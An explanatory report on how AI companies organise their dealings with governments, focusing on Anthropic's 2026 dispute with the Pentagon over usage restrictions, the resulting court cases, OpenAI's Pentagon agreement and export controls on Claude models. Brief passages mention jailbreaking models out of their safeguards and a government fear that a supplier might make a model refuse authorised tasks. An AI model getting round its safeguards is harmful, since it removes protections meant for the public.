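# Who answers for government dealings and model-access negotiations inside AI companies

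## What AI companies negotiate with governments, and which executives do it

The same government can buy a company's advanced artificial intelligence (AI) models, regulate their release, license their export and issue permits for the data centers that run them. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, and OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, both expanded their government-facing offices during 2025 and 2026. The people who speak to officials for AI companies range from hired lobbyists and account managers to company founders. Titles and announcements show fairly well who these people are, but they show much less about who can commit the company or who has to answer for a commitment that turns out badly.

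In an Axios interview, *Reimagining government + business + AI* (2026), OpenAI's chief global affairs officer, Chris Lehane, argued that AI companies need contracts and light regulation from government, while government needs AI systems. He thought the two depend on each other so much that managing them might require a new public-private hybrid. As a lobbyist, Lehane has reasons to present the relationship as a partnership, but his account of what each side needs is a fair guide to what they bargain over.

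### Four subjects of negotiation

Some talks concern testing before release, in which government specialists check an unreleased model for dangerous abilities, such as skill at cyberattacks. In the United States those specialists work at the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department. The company and the government have to settle how early the testers get the model, whether they also get a version without its safeguards, how long they may take, and whether the company holds the release until they finish. In early June 2026 companies were still waiting for an executive order from President Donald Trump that could require them to share new models with regulators before release, according to Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026).

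Companies also negotiate whether a finished model may go on sale, and to whom. In 2026 the Trump administration used an export control, a legal restriction on giving a technology to foreigners without a license, to stop Anthropic from selling its Mythos 5 and Fable 5 models to foreign customers. Dastin (2026) described the ban as temporary and gave national security as the reason in the Reuters report *Anthropic names global affairs chief to tackle AI policy*. FedScoop's *Anthropic taps Microsoft, AWS alum Teresa Carlson to lead public sector work* reported that the administration dropped the restrictions after discussions with the company. Officials had feared that users could "jailbreak" the models, meaning trick them out of their safeguards, and then misuse them.

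When a government is itself the customer, it and the company have to agree on terms of use. Unlike most software suppliers, Anthropic cared how its customer used the product, and a standoff over its limits on the US military's use of Claude ended with the Pentagon blacklisting the company's technology. FedScoop described the result as a government-wide ban and a "supply-chain risk" label, a finding that a supplier endangers government systems. Anthropic sued, and in July 2026 emails from the original dispute entered the court record, which is unusual because most such negotiations leave no public record.

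AI companies deal with a different set of officials when they seek computing capacity. A data center needs land, electricity, a grid connection and permits, and in the United States much of that is up to states, counties and utility regulators. OpenAI has advertised for a community engagement lead for Ohio and an economic development lead. Both posts are in its Compute department, which obtains and runs its chips and data centers, rather than in the department that handles public policy.

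These subjects overlap in practice. The export controls of 2026 began with a technical concern about safeguards, but within days the question had become which customers could buy. A negotiator would have needed to understand both jailbreaks and export law.

### The officials across the table

AI companies deal with more than one official in Washington. Axios' *Inside the White House's AI power center* described the officials' roles during the 2026 G7 summit, a week after the export controls took effect. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick, who had signed the letter that set off the confrontation with Anthropic, was holding meetings alongside the summit on wider access to advanced models. Chris Fall of CAISI, which is part of the Commerce Department, was running technical meetings in Washington. So the department was handling both customer access and testing, at very different levels of rank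 and detail.

Other officials were involved without a formal AI role. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent does not directly oversee AI testing, but he was the point of contact when Amazon, a large investor in Anthropic, raised concerns about safety issues at Anthropic. Susie Wiles, the White House chief of staff, took up Bessent's worry about what Mythos could do to the financial sector and helped reopen communication with Anthropic. Ryan Baasch of the National Economic Council, the president's economic policy staff, had worked on getting federal law to override state AI laws. National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross was also holding technical meetings. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth's department is responsible for military terms of use.

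The posts and the signature on the letter are matters of record. Axios's reporting on relations among these people comes mostly from unnamed sources, who described a deepening clash between Bessent and Cairncross over Treasury's role in AI. A White House spokesperson said on the record that the two were working closely together. One unnamed source also called Bessent "the more reasonable actor" compared with Hegseth. If there is some truth in that, a company would be tempted to take its case to whichever official seems friendliest, and it would then need someone who knows what each colleague has told each official. The people involved in AI policy also change. David Sacks, an architect of the administration's AI policy, had already stepped back from daily work by then, and fellow adviser Sriram Krishnan was about to leave.

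### Conducting, deciding and answering

Larkfield, an imaginary AI company, plans to release a new model in six weeks. A national cybersecurity agency wants its analysts to have the model now, without the refusals that normally block questions about hacking. On Monday the agency contacts three parts of the company. Its procurement officer writes to the account manager who sold the agency its current subscription, its deputy director phones Larkfield's head of policy, an old colleague, and its engineers email the safety team to ask for test results.

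By Wednesday the agency has three honest replies from Larkfield. The account manager thinks early access should be possible and quotes a price. The head of policy says Larkfield wants to help and mentions a date. The safety team explains that it has tested the model only with the refusals on and cannot vouch for it without them. Officials at the agency could reasonably believe they have a deal with some technical details outstanding, although nobody at Larkfield has decided anything.

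Larkfield's chief executive now makes the head of policy the lead negotiator, who conducts the talks, and everyone else forwards the agency's messages to that office. The head of policy also gets delegated authority, the power to agree to terms without going back to the chief executive or the board. This authority covers the start date and the number of analysts, but the chief executive still decides whether to switch off the refusals. The head of safety becomes the accountable executive, who will have to explain to the board what happened if an analyst's login leaks and a criminal gains access to the unrestricted model.

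Holding the head of safety responsible is fair only if they could have blocked the deal, or at least raised an objection with the chief executive before the decision. Otherwise the company has only decided in advance whom to blame.

In a small company, the chief executive does all three jobs. This is fast, but it has a disadvantage in negotiations. A negotiator with limited authority can say "I have to take this back" and get a night to think and a chance to ask the engineers, while a chief executive meeting with a cabinet secretary has no such excuse. However, officials soon learn which negotiators cannot commit their company, and go to their superiors instead.

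AI companies publish only titles, duties and sometimes a reporting line for their government-facing posts. These details are mostly evidence of who conducts talks. The posts at Anthropic and OpenAI compare as follows.

| Function | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Government affairs | Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, chief global affairs officer, under president Daniela Amodei | Chris Lehane, chief global affairs officer |
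| Public policy | Sarah Heck, head of public policy | Ann O'Leary, vice president of global policy |
| Government sales | Teresa Carlson, global head of public sector | Joseph Larson, vice president and head of government |
| Legal | Brian Israel, chief legal officer; Elena Leichty, general counsel | A separate legal department |
| Technical testing | Frontier Red Team, under Jack Clark, head of public benefit | Research, security and preparedness teams |

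### Anthropic

Tino Cuéllar became Anthropic's first chief global affairs officer in August 2026. Anthropic announced that he would lead its work on "policy, strategic international engagement, and government relationships worldwide". Dastin reported for Reuters on August 4 that, according to a company spokesperson, Cuéllar reports to Daniela Amodei, Anthropic's president and co-founder, and his job includes managing relations with the US government. At the end of September, Pho (2026) described him as the company's "global face" in *Who is Tino Cuéllar*, a profile for the San Francisco news site Mission Local.

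Cuéllar had previously been a justice of the California Supreme Court and president of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, a policy research institution, and had worked in the White House and federal agencies under three presidents. A 2025 study he co-led informed SB 53, a California law on AI safety reporting and whistleblowers that Anthropic endorsed. Dastin described his assignment as finding common ground with a Republican administration, a delicate task for someone who served in Barack Obama's White House. Oren Cass, founder of the conservative think tank American Compass, predicted that Cuéllar would be "open-minded" toward the administration's positions, though Cass is a friend and was vouching for his character more than forecasting what he would do.

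Since January 2026 Cuéllar had also been a trustee of Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body of financially disinterested outsiders that can elect a majority of the company's board. He stepped down from the trust to take the job, and the trust is to choose his successor. As a trustee he had helped choose Anthropic's directors, and he now works for one of them, Daniela Amodei. She is president and also chairs the board, according to the *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) that Anthropic filed in October to sell shares to the public.

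The announcement does not specify what Cuéllar may agree to alone. Leading the work on government relationships could mean settling terms with a cabinet secretary himself, or preparing the meeting at which a founder settles them. The year's most serious talks, over export controls, do not resolve this because the controls had begun and ended before he arrived. Co-founder Tom Brown, whose field is computing, took part in those talks.

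Sarah Heck's title causes confusion mainly because it varies between sources from different months. In February 2026 the Washington Examiner's *Anthropic brings on policy heavyweight from Trump’s first term* still named co-founder Jack Clark as head of policy. In March Anthropic announced that Heck, who had joined as head of external affairs, would lead an enlarged policy team as head of public policy, the most recent title the company has confirmed. The team works on subjects including model safety and transparency, export controls, infrastructure investment and protecting households from higher electricity bills, which relate to at least three of the four kinds of negotiation. Heck came from the payments company Stripe and had earlier worked at the White House National Security Council.

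In an older article, *As Tech Leaders Flatter Trump, Anthropic Takes a Cooler Approach*, Varnham O'Regan wrote that Anthropic nearly hired a Republican for its top government relations job, but decided against it after internal discussion and promoted Heck. Two people familiar with the situation said the company's earlier hiring of former Biden staff had annoyed administration officials who worked on AI. If the account is right, people above the policy team considered the chief lobbyist's politics and judged that some friction with the administration was acceptable.

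Heck's current position can only be inferred. A head of public policy would naturally report to Cuéllar, who leads "policy", but the August announcement doesn't mention Heck.

Clark, a co-founder, meanwhile became head of public benefit and leads the Anthropic Institute, which researches the effects of advanced AI. The institute took in the Frontier Red Team, whose staff stress-test models to find the limits of what they can do. These staff would know whether an official's fear about a model is well founded, but they work for Clark, outside the policy team.

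Anthropic also has a separate leader for government sales. In July 2026 Teresa Carlson, who had spent about two decades building government business at Microsoft and Amazon Web Services, became the company's first global head of public sector. GovCon Wire's *Teresa Carlson Joins Anthropic as Global Head of Public Sector* described the job as working with government customers and partners. FedScoop did not report whom Carlson answers to, but Kate Earle Jensen, head of the Americas, welcomed her in a statement, which suggests that she belongs to the commercial side of the company. An agency that wants Claude will therefore probably meet Carlson's people first, and Cuéllar's if the terms become a political problem. The Pentagon dispute, which began as a contract negotiation, shows how quickly that can happen.

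Anthropic's general counsel has also moved into government work. Jeffrey Bleich, a former diplomat, took the job in August 2025 and reported to Brian Israel, the chief legal officer, according to Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic Taps New General Counsel Amid AI Firm's Funding Push* (2025). Legal Business' *Anthropic names new general counsel as current GC steps into policy role* reported that Bleich has since become an "international special envoy" and that Elena Leichty, previously associate general counsel, replaced him. Law360's *Anthropic Appoints New General Counsel* described his new work as coordinating with international governments. That is close to the "strategic international engagement" in Cuéllar's duties, so a foreign minister's office could plausibly contact either of them.

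Daniela Amodei comes closest to being the executive to whom all these functions report. Axios' *Anthropic promotes Sasha de Marigny to chief communications officer* (2025) noted that de Marigny, like Cuéllar, reported to her on taking up the post. Public statements and government relations thus had the same superior, which is sensible because a blog post can ruin a negotiation. There is no comparable statement about who oversees government sales, legal and testing. The company also keeps adding outward-facing work. In *Anthropic is launching a 'presidential engagement' effort to advise candidates on AI*, Forlini (2026) reported a plan to brief candidates of both parties before the 2028 election.

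### OpenAI

Lehane has the same title at OpenAI that Cuéllar has at Anthropic, but his team is more like a campaign organization. In September 2026 the global affairs team hired three people for state policy, among them Jessica Schumer, a former Obama official who had run Amazon's policy work in New York, and Caulder Harvill-Childs, a Republican who came from Meta. Axios' *OpenAI expands policy team amid legislative headwinds* (2026) explained that the hires support Lehane's plan to get large states to adopt similar rules, which would work as a national standard while Congress fails to pass one. He calls this "reverse federalism".

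Several people below Lehane lead parts of OpenAI's policy work. Ann O'Leary, once chief of staff to California governor Gavin Newsom, joined in January 2026 as vice president of global policy, a new post. Her former law firm, Jenner & Block, announced the move in *Ann O'Leary, Senior Government and Public Policy Litigation Leader, Joins OpenAI* (2026). OpenAI also has a head of global national security policy, who would supervise the person hired through its job advertisement *National Security Lead, State and Local Government, Global Affairs*.

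The advertisement says the new hire will be OpenAI's "primary policy representative" on homeland security for states and large cities. A police commissioner might easily mistake someone in that role for the person who decides. The tasks are to build relationships with officials, draft briefs, represent the company at meetings, track legislation and coordinate with the legal, security, preparedness and public sector teams. These are all part of conducting government dealings, and the listed responsibilities include no power to approve a deployment or agree to terms. The post is for a "senior individual contributor", who manages no staff.

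Another part of OpenAI handles government sales. Joseph Larson is OpenAI's vice president and head of government, according to a biography at CSIS, a Washington think tank. He was previously a senior executive at Anduril, a defense technology company, and ran the Pentagon's work on AI for warfare as a deputy chief digital and AI officer. Potomac Officers Club's *Joseph Larson* credits him with leading engagement with "local, state, federal, and international government partners". Those words could also describe Lehane's job, but the purpose of Larson's engagement is to supply agencies with products through his unit, OpenAI for Government. OpenAI's job advertisement *Federal Account Director, National Security* places the government sales team under Go To Market, the company's general commercial organization.

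Larkfield's problem is visible in OpenAI's description of its cyber work for agencies. In an advertisement for a head of government cyber, OpenAI listed eight teams that share this work: OpenAI for Government, Product, Research, Security, Product Policy, Legal, Global Affairs and Communications. All eight can have a legitimate interest in the same agency request. The list is good evidence that OpenAI expects the teams to cooperate, but it doesn't show which of them can refuse a request.

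OpenAI's vacancy list points to computing capacity as another channel for dealing with governments. Besides the Ohio post, the company was looking for a business development lead in Compute, a clean energy lead in Scaling, and an infrastructure contracts lawyer in Legal. A governor who wants a data center and also has an AI safety bill to sign would deal with Compute about the data center and with Global Affairs about the bill.

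### Google, Microsoft and Meta

These companies had large government affairs offices long before they sold AI models. The titles below are as of 2025 and early 2026, and some may have changed hands since.

Kent Walker, president of global affairs at Google and its parent Alphabet, oversaw both legal and policy work. Google DeepMind, the laboratory behind the Gemini models, had its own policy staff, so officials with a question about Gemini could go to either team. Google Public Sector, a subsidiary within the cloud business, handled sales to US agencies. At Microsoft, vice chair and president Brad Smith also oversaw both legal and government affairs. Meta split the two between Joel Kaplan, who became chief global affairs officer in January 2025, and a chief legal officer. A year later, Meta appointed Dina Powell McCormick, a former deputy national security adviser, as president and vice chairman.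 Her job included working with governments to finance Meta's computing infrastructure.

Google and Microsoft each put law and policy under one executive. This removes one common dispute, over whether a politically helpful promise is also safe to put in a contract, but it doesn't reduce the split between the people who talk to officials and the people who test the model.

Chief executives still appear in person, however their companies staff government affairs. The photograph above Forlini's article shows Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Mark Zuckerberg of Meta with Trump outside the West Wing on September 29, 2026, when Trump briefed the press after a meeting on AI. Anthropic's chief global affairs officer had been in the job for eight weeks by then.

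### What lobbying filings reveal, and what they leave out

US law requires companies to disclose some names publicly. Under the Lobbying Disclosure Act of 1995, a lobbying firm must register each client with Congress, and a company with its own lobbyists must register itself. Two firms registered Anthropic as a client at the end of 2025, and their forms show that these disclosures are useful but limited.

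Fierce Government Relations' *Lobbying Registration* (2025), effective November 1, names six lobbyists for Anthropic and lists government posts they had held in the previous twenty years. One had been a deputy executive secretary at the National Security Council and policy director for Representative Elise Stefanik, and another had been a special assistant to Trump in his first term. The subjects listed are the administration's AI Action Plan, AI safety, national security, export controls, power generation and permitting, and infrastructure investment. The form showed, months before the export controls on Claude, that Anthropic was paying people with Republican connections to lobby on export controls.

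The second firm disclosed far less about the issues it would lobby on. Kountoupes Denham Carr & Reid's *Lobbying Registration* (2025), effective December 17, names four lobbyists, two of them former aides to Republican members of Congress. It describes the issues in one line about the "safety, development and use of artificial intelligence", which could cover anything Anthropic does. Both firms used the same form, but the law largely lets the filer decide how much detail to give.

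Both registrations followed a public quarrel in October 2025, when Sacks attacked an essay by Clark about the dangers of AI. The Washington Examiner noted that Anthropic was using firms with ties to each party. Registrations don't include a client's motives, so they don't show whether Anthropic hired the firms to repair the damage from the quarrel.

The registration form also has no space for the client's own people. Neither form names an Anthropic executive, so a reader cannot tell who instructs the lobbyists or who approves what they offer. Neither form names the officials the lobbyists met. The quarterly reports that follow a registration add the money involved and the chambers and agencies the lobbyists contacted, but they don't name individual officials either.

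The act's definition of a lobbyist leaves a bigger gap. It covers only people who make more than one lobbying contact and spend at least a fifth of their time for that client on lobbying over three months. Talks about a federal contract or license can count as lobbying if the official is senior enough, but a chief executive or co-founder who spends a few days in a quarter with cabinet secretaries, and the rest running the company, falls below the time threshold. The filings are therefore most complete for hired lobbyists and least complete for the people with the power to commit the company. They also cover only federal lobbying, which leaves out Lehane's work on state laws (states keep their own registers) and Bleich's work with foreign governments.

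The registration forms also have no line for political donations, such as the $20 million that Anthropic (2026) announced in February it was giving to Public First Action, a political group. In OpenAI's case, the donors were its co-founder and president, Greg Brockman, and his wife Anna, who gave $25 million to Leading the Future, a political fundraising network. That is about a third of the network's funds, according to the Revolving Door Project, a campaign group critical of corporate influence. OpenAI's global affairs team stated on June 1, 2026 that the company does not direct the network or see into its operations. The Revolving Door Project sees a contradiction, citing a Wall Street Journal report that Lehane took part in early conversations about the need for industry-friendly policies. The contradiction is weaker than it looks, since a person can join early conversations about a project,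 or give to it privately, without directing it later. But an official who meets Brockman cannot separate his role as a donor from his role as OpenAI's president.

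## Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon over terms of use

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, negotiated with the Pentagon himself in the winter of 2025–26. He exchanged draft contract language with the department's negotiator, met the defense secretary and published the company's refusal under his own name. The most detailed record of the talks is Judge Rita Lin's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), issued on August 27 in the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California. Her account draws on emails and sworn declarations, so it is better supported than press reports based on unnamed officials, but it covers only the facts she needed to decide the lawsuit.

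### The two restrictions

American defense and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024. In March 2025 the Pentagon (the Defense Department, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War) began using a special version called Claude Gov. In July it awarded Anthropic a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. The usage policy, which lists what customers promise not to do with Claude, allowed the Pentagon some uses that it denied ordinary customers, such as offensive cyber operations and the analysis of foreign intelligence. But it always prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which weapons attack without a person making the decision.

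In the fall of 2025, Anthropic and the Pentagon discussed putting Claude on GenAI.mil, the department's AI platform. The Pentagon wanted Anthropic to drop every restriction and accept a clause allowing "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept two. On January 9, 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered his department to put an "any lawful use" provision into every contract for AI services. After that, Hegseth would have had to depart from his own order to make an exception for Anthropic.

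Amodei gave different reasons for the two restrictions. He thought Claude was not yet reliable enough for autonomous weapons, where a mistake could kill the wrong people. His concern about surveillance was that Congress had written the law before AI could sift data on millions of people. The Next Web (2026), drawing on emails from the court record, reported his objection that US law permits some domestic surveillance. For instance, an agency that promised to stay within the law could still lawfully obtain location records in bulk and have an AI system assemble them into a file on each person.

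Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing either restriction. It could not see what the Pentagon typed into Claude, or alter or shut down a model once the Pentagon had deployed it. The restrictions were promises in a contract, and the Pentagon objected to a supplier being able to demand them at all, an ability Hegseth called "veto power".

### Amodei's talks with Emil Michael

The Pentagon's negotiator was Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering, who exchanged emails with Amodei from December 4, 2025 to March 4, 2026. *Pentagon’s Anthropic feud deepened after tense exchange over missile attacks* (Albergotti, 2026) reports that in early December Michael asked Amodei to imagine hypersonic missiles flying toward the United States, and that Amodei's answer outraged him. Michael later told the court that Anthropic's leaders had said in a December 4 meeting that the Pentagon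 would have to call the company in real time to get an exception to a restriction.

These are probably two accounts of the same conversation. Anthropic may have meant the exception as a concession, but Michael described it in an official memorandum as a demand for "an approval role in the operational decision chain". Lin found no evidence that Anthropic sought a say over operations beyond its usage policy.

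In January Michael told Amodei that the restrictions were "just not workable" and offered him one more chance to agree on principles. In reply, Amodei explained his proposed safeguards in detail and said they came from knowledge of how the models behave. He also offered more than once to help the Pentagon move to another supplier. Lin described the private correspondence as consistently respectful, but the public exchanges that followed were not.

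Other people at Anthropic played smaller parts. Sarah Heck went with Amodei to meet Hegseth on February 24, and the court used her sworn account of the meeting because the government didn't dispute it. Another executive, whom the court papers don't name, apparently questioned the use of Claude in a military operation while talking to a software vendor. Amodei assured the Pentagon that the company had no objection to that use, but Michael's memorandum still cited this one executive's remark as evidence that "Anthropic leadership" was hostile.

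### The refusal

Hegseth told Amodei and Heck on February 24 that Claude had "exquisite capabilities" and that their concerns were understandable. He then gave them until 5 p.m. on Friday, February 27, to accept "all lawful uses". If they refused, he would designate Anthropic a supply-chain risk and cut it off from the department and its partners. He said he might instead invoke the Defense Production Act, which lets the government compel companies to supply what national defense needs. Lin later pointed out that the two threats were hard to reconcile because they treated Anthropic as both dangerous and indispensable.

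The Pentagon sent new wording overnight on February 25–26. Anthropic responded that the text made "virtually no progress" and contained legal language that would let the department disregard the safeguards at will, as quoted in Axios' *Anthropic says Pentagon's "final offer" is unacceptable* (2026). The company still expected to keep negotiating. By then, Michael was publicly calling Amodei a liar with a "God complex."

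Amodei (2026) stated the refusal in his own name the same day, in *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War*. He began with his belief in using AI to defend democracies and listed the classified work Anthropic had taken on before its competitors. He accepted that the department, not private companies, makes military decisions. But he wrote that some uses could undermine democratic values or were beyond what current technology could do safely, and that Anthropic "cannot in good conscience" give the Pentagon the access it wanted.

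At 3:47 p.m. on February 27, before the deadline, President Trump posted an order for every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, with six months for departments such as the Pentagon to phase it out. The Decoder's *Inside the Anthropic Pentagon breakdown*, citing the New York Times' sources, reported that Trump had told Hegseth that morning that the post was already written. If so, nothing Amodei offered that afternoon was likely to change the outcome.

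### When the designation happened

Hegseth posted his own order a little over an hour after Trump's. He directed his department to designate Anthropic a supply-chain risk and declared that no company doing business with the military could do any business with Anthropic. Michael wrote the four-page memorandum justifying the designation the following Monday, March 2. Hegseth signed the formal determination on March 3, and Anthropic received the letter on March 4.

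Published accounts pick different dates from this sequence. *At the heart of Anthropic's clashes with the U.S. government* (Kahn, 2026) puts the designation in April, but the court papers rule that out. The order to designate came on February 27, and the designation followed on March 3. Hegseth made two determinations on March 3, one under section 3252 of the laws on the armed forces and the other under section 4713 of the laws on public contracts, as the text in The Volokh Conspiracy's *D.C. Circuit Declines to Stay Department of War's "Supply-Chain Risk" Designation* (2026) confirms.

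The letter was narrower than Hegseth's post. In *Where things stand with the Department of War*, Amodei (2026) told customers on March 5 that the letter covered Claude only where they used it as a direct part of Pentagon contracts. Most customers were therefore formally unaffected, but more than a hundred business customers had contacted Anthropic in alarm. The company estimated that the government's measures could reduce its 2026 revenue by several billion dollars if they took full effect.

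### Who could have accepted a compromise

Talks continued after the designation. On the morning of March 4, Michael sent Amodei revised language that he had reviewed with the department's lawyers, and wrote, "I think we are very close here". The next day, Bloomberg's *Anthropic Reopens Talks with Pentagon After AI Safety Feud* (2026) reported that Amodei had resumed negotiations.

In an internal message that leaked that week, Amodei wrote that near the end of the negotiations the department had offered to accept Anthropic's terms if the company deleted one phrase, about the "analysis of bulk acquired data". He found this very suspicious, because the phrase described exactly the surveillance that worried him most. The message is one side's account, written in anger, and the passage comes from a secondhand copy in techyes' *Anthropic pentagon discussions ai deal*. But like Michael's email,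 it suggests that the last disagreement was over a few words.

Amodei seems to have had the authority to accept or reject those words. He personally exchanged the drafts, and nothing in the court's account shows him waiting for anyone's approval. Michael, a lead negotiator, could bring back language from the department's lawyers, but he was below both Hegseth, who had set the policy, and Trump, who had announced the punishment.

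The only body above Amodei was Anthropic's board, and it is not known whether he consulted it. Lin's sixteen-page statement of the facts doesn't mention the board. That is only weak evidence that Amodei didn't consult it, since the case was about the government's conduct and Anthropic had no reason to produce board minutes. Informal consultation would have been easy, as his sister Daniela was the company's president. Directors would normally expect to hear about a decision that might cost billions of dollars before the chief executive published it.

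Axios' *How Anthropic's Pentagon deal could get revived* (2026) reported in late March that many people at Anthropic, or advising Amodei, believed they had been very close to an acceptable agreement and were pressing him and the Pentagon to restart talks quietly. These sources are anonymous and may have described a deal as close to encourage one. Even if they did, they treated Amodei as the person at Anthropic they had to persuade.

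### The April meeting at the White House

Anthropic announced its newest model, Mythos, on April 7 and limited access to selected organizations because the model could find and exploit weaknesses in software. Anthropic was by then suing the Pentagon, but the Treasury wanted access and some intelligence agencies were already testing the model. Agencies were free to ask for access because Lin had suspended Trump's order to them on March 26.

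On Friday, April 17, Amodei met Susie Wiles, the White House chief of staff, and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent. Axios' *Anthropic's peace talks* reported before the meeting that negotiations with the Pentagon had cooled after the lawsuits and that Anthropic had hired consultants with ties to Trump. Kahn identifies one of the firms as Ballard Partners, a Republican-leaning lobbying firm.

Both sides tried to keep the Pentagon dispute out of the discussion, according to a source in Axios' *Bessent and Wiles met Anthropic's Amodei in sign of thaw*. They expected the next steps to concern how other departments would use Mythos. Keeping the dispute separate meant Wiles could get Treasury access to Mythos without overruling Hegseth, and Anthropic could rebuild relations with civilian agencies without giving up the restrictions or its lawsuits. Another US official told Axios that every agency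 except the Pentagon wanted to use Anthropic.

Anthropic and the White House both publicly called the meeting productive, and the White House added that it was introductory. Neither announced any terms. An unnamed White House official stressed that any new technology for possible government use would first need a period of technical evaluation (Boak and O'Brien, 2026, *White House chief of staff to meet with Anthropic CEO*). The meeting restored contact at a senior level but, on the available evidence, decided nothing else.

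A Trump adviser told Axios that the problem had been "elevated to Susie to hear Dario out". The government could move a failed negotiation to someone who had not taken part in it, but Anthropic again sent Dario Amodei, who had met with Hegseth in February.

The separation did not last in court, where Anthropic's lawyers raised the Mythos discussions and Lin counted them against the government. She reasoned that officials who believed Anthropic might sabotage their systems would be unlikely to ask for its most powerful model.

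### Two courts and two results

Anthropic had filed two cases on March 9 because the two statutes send challenges to different courts. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California considered Trump's order, Hegseth's post and the designation under section 3252. Lin ruled for Anthropic on nearly everything. She held that the government had violated the First Amendment by punishing the company for its public criticism, and the Fifth by giving it no chance to respond beforehand. Section 3252 covers the risk that an "adversary" may sabotage a system. Lin found that Anthropic's conduct did not fit that definition, and that the statute gave Hegseth no power to forbid military contractors from doing unrelated business with the company.

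Michael's role also counted against the government. Pentagon regulations require a risk assessment from the under secretary for intelligence, but Michael wrote it while he was still negotiating the contract. Two days later, he emailed Amodei that a deal was very close. Lin found the email hard to reconcile with his description of Anthropic as an unacceptable threat to national security. Whether or not Michael acted in bad faith, his part in the negotiations left him poorly placed to assess the risk impartially.

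The ruling left the Pentagon free to choose another supplier, and it was already doing so. Michael had said in June that the department was about two-thirds of the way through replacing Anthropic's technology, according to MeriTalk. A week after the ruling, he said Anthropic was still a designated supply-chain risk, as the Washington Examiner's *Pentagon confirms Anthropic remains a ‘supply chain risk’ despite court ruling* (2026) reported. The determination under section 4713 was separate and still in force, so his statement did not defy the court.

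The D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, was reviewing that second determination and had refused on April 8 to suspend it. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* quotes the judges weighing a "relatively contained risk of financial harm" to one company against judicial interference in military procurement during a war. On September 25 the court ruled 2–1 for the Pentagon. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that the department "reasonably feared" Anthropic might design Claude to refuse tasks that the department considered authorized and necessary (Huamani, 2026, *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*).

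The two courts differed mainly in how much they trusted the government's stated fear. The Pentagon first warned that Anthropic could shut Claude down mid-operation, but dropped this claim once Anthropic showed that it had no access to deployed models. It then argued that the company might tamper with a future version before delivery. Lin saw the change of argument as a sign that the reasons were a pretext, and noted that the Pentagon tests each model before using it. The majority in Washington accepted the fear of tampering as reasonable and left the defense secretary to weigh such risks.

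Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit on October 13 to rehear the case. On November 20, Morse (2026) expected the court to agree to a rehearing, because it had reversed rulings favoring the executive in three major cases since 2018 (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*). The case was still open in November, and in the meantime the September decision lets the Pentagon keep removing Claude and bar its use in defense work.

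### OpenAI's agreement

OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, announced an agreement with the Pentagon on X late on February 27, within hours of the break with Anthropic. He wrote that the department agreed with OpenAI in opposing domestic mass surveillance and insisting on human responsibility for the use of force, and that the agreement reflected both principles.

The Decoder, again citing the New York Times' sources, reported that Altman had been courting the administration before the announcement and that Michael had come to prefer him to Amodei. This makes Altman the most likely person to have settled the main terms, though it doesn't show who negotiated the wording. Katrina Mulligan, who led OpenAI's national security partnerships, helped defend the agreement in public afterward.

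OpenAI's contract allowed the Pentagon to use its models for "any lawful purpose", the clause Anthropic had refused. According to Kahn, the contract also noted that existing laws and policies did not allow fully autonomous weapons or domestic mass surveillance. OpenAI argued that it had further protection because the models would run only in the cloud, with its own safety systems and security-cleared staff involved. In his leaked message, Amodei called this "safety theater". He later apologized for the tone.

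Many users dropped ChatGPT for Claude, and Altman changed the terms within days. On March 2 he published new terms under which the Pentagon would not intentionally use OpenAI's systems for domestic surveillance of Americans, including through commercially purchased personal data. Intelligence agencies such as the National Security Agency would need another contract change before using the service. Altman conceded that he had rushed the announcement and that it had looked opportunistic.

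The new language partly overlapped with the phrase about bulk data that Amodei said he had refused to delete. OpenAI got a written limit on surveillance, although it covered only intentional use and left the general clause in place. It is unclear whether Anthropic could have gotten the same wording. The Pentagon may have agreed to it because it liked OpenAI, or only because a second supplier had become too valuable to lose.

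### What Amodei's direct role gained and cost

Amodei's presence made the refusal believable because officials could not go over his head for a softer answer. Anthropic then bore the consequences of refusing, which is better evidence of its sincerity than any published principle. Customers and AI researchers noticed, including some at rival companies. The offer Amodei described, to accept everything except one phrase, would also suggest that Anthropic's firmness led the Pentagon to compromise, though Michael's emails don't show who had given up what.

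Because Amodei negotiated with the government himself, the argument about a contract became an argument about him. Michael attacked his character, Hegseth accused him by name of "duplicity" in a post, and the government included his message to staff among its exhibits. Amodei was also criticizing the administration's views on military AI in essays and interviews during the negotiations. Lin ruled that the government may not punish such criticism, but the criticism still made it difficult for Michael to concede anything to him, and Anthropic had no more senior executive to take over.

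A different negotiator might also have failed. Hegseth's January instruction applied to every supplier, Trump apparently had his post ready before the deadline, and Heck's presence on February 24 changed nothing. A chief executive can also negotiate personally and remain flexible, as Altman did when he revised his agreement in three days. However, he had accepted the general clause, so he could adjust the wording without appearing to abandon a principle.

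Anthropic could have had different people defend the principle and negotiate the wording. The board could have adopted the two restrictions as company policy, and Amodei could have defended them in public while someone else worked through drafts with Michael. Amodei could then have joined the talks in the last week as someone new to them. Anthropic did something similar in June, in the dispute over export controls, when Amodei took part in the first calls and then let colleagues lead.

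## The export controls on Claude Fable 5 and Anthropic's change of lead negotiator

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on June 9, 2026. Both run on the same model, which is better at hacking than all but the best human experts. Fable 5 was for the general public and had safeguards that blocked most hacking-related requests. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards, and Anthropic offered it only to members of Project Glasswing, organizations that use the model to find and fix flaws in their own systems. On June 12 the Commerce Department put both models under export controls, and that evening Anthropic switched them off for all customers worldwide. The department lifted the last of the controls on June 30. During those 18 days, co-founder Tom Brown took over dealings with the government from Dario Amodei.

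### The warning from Amazon

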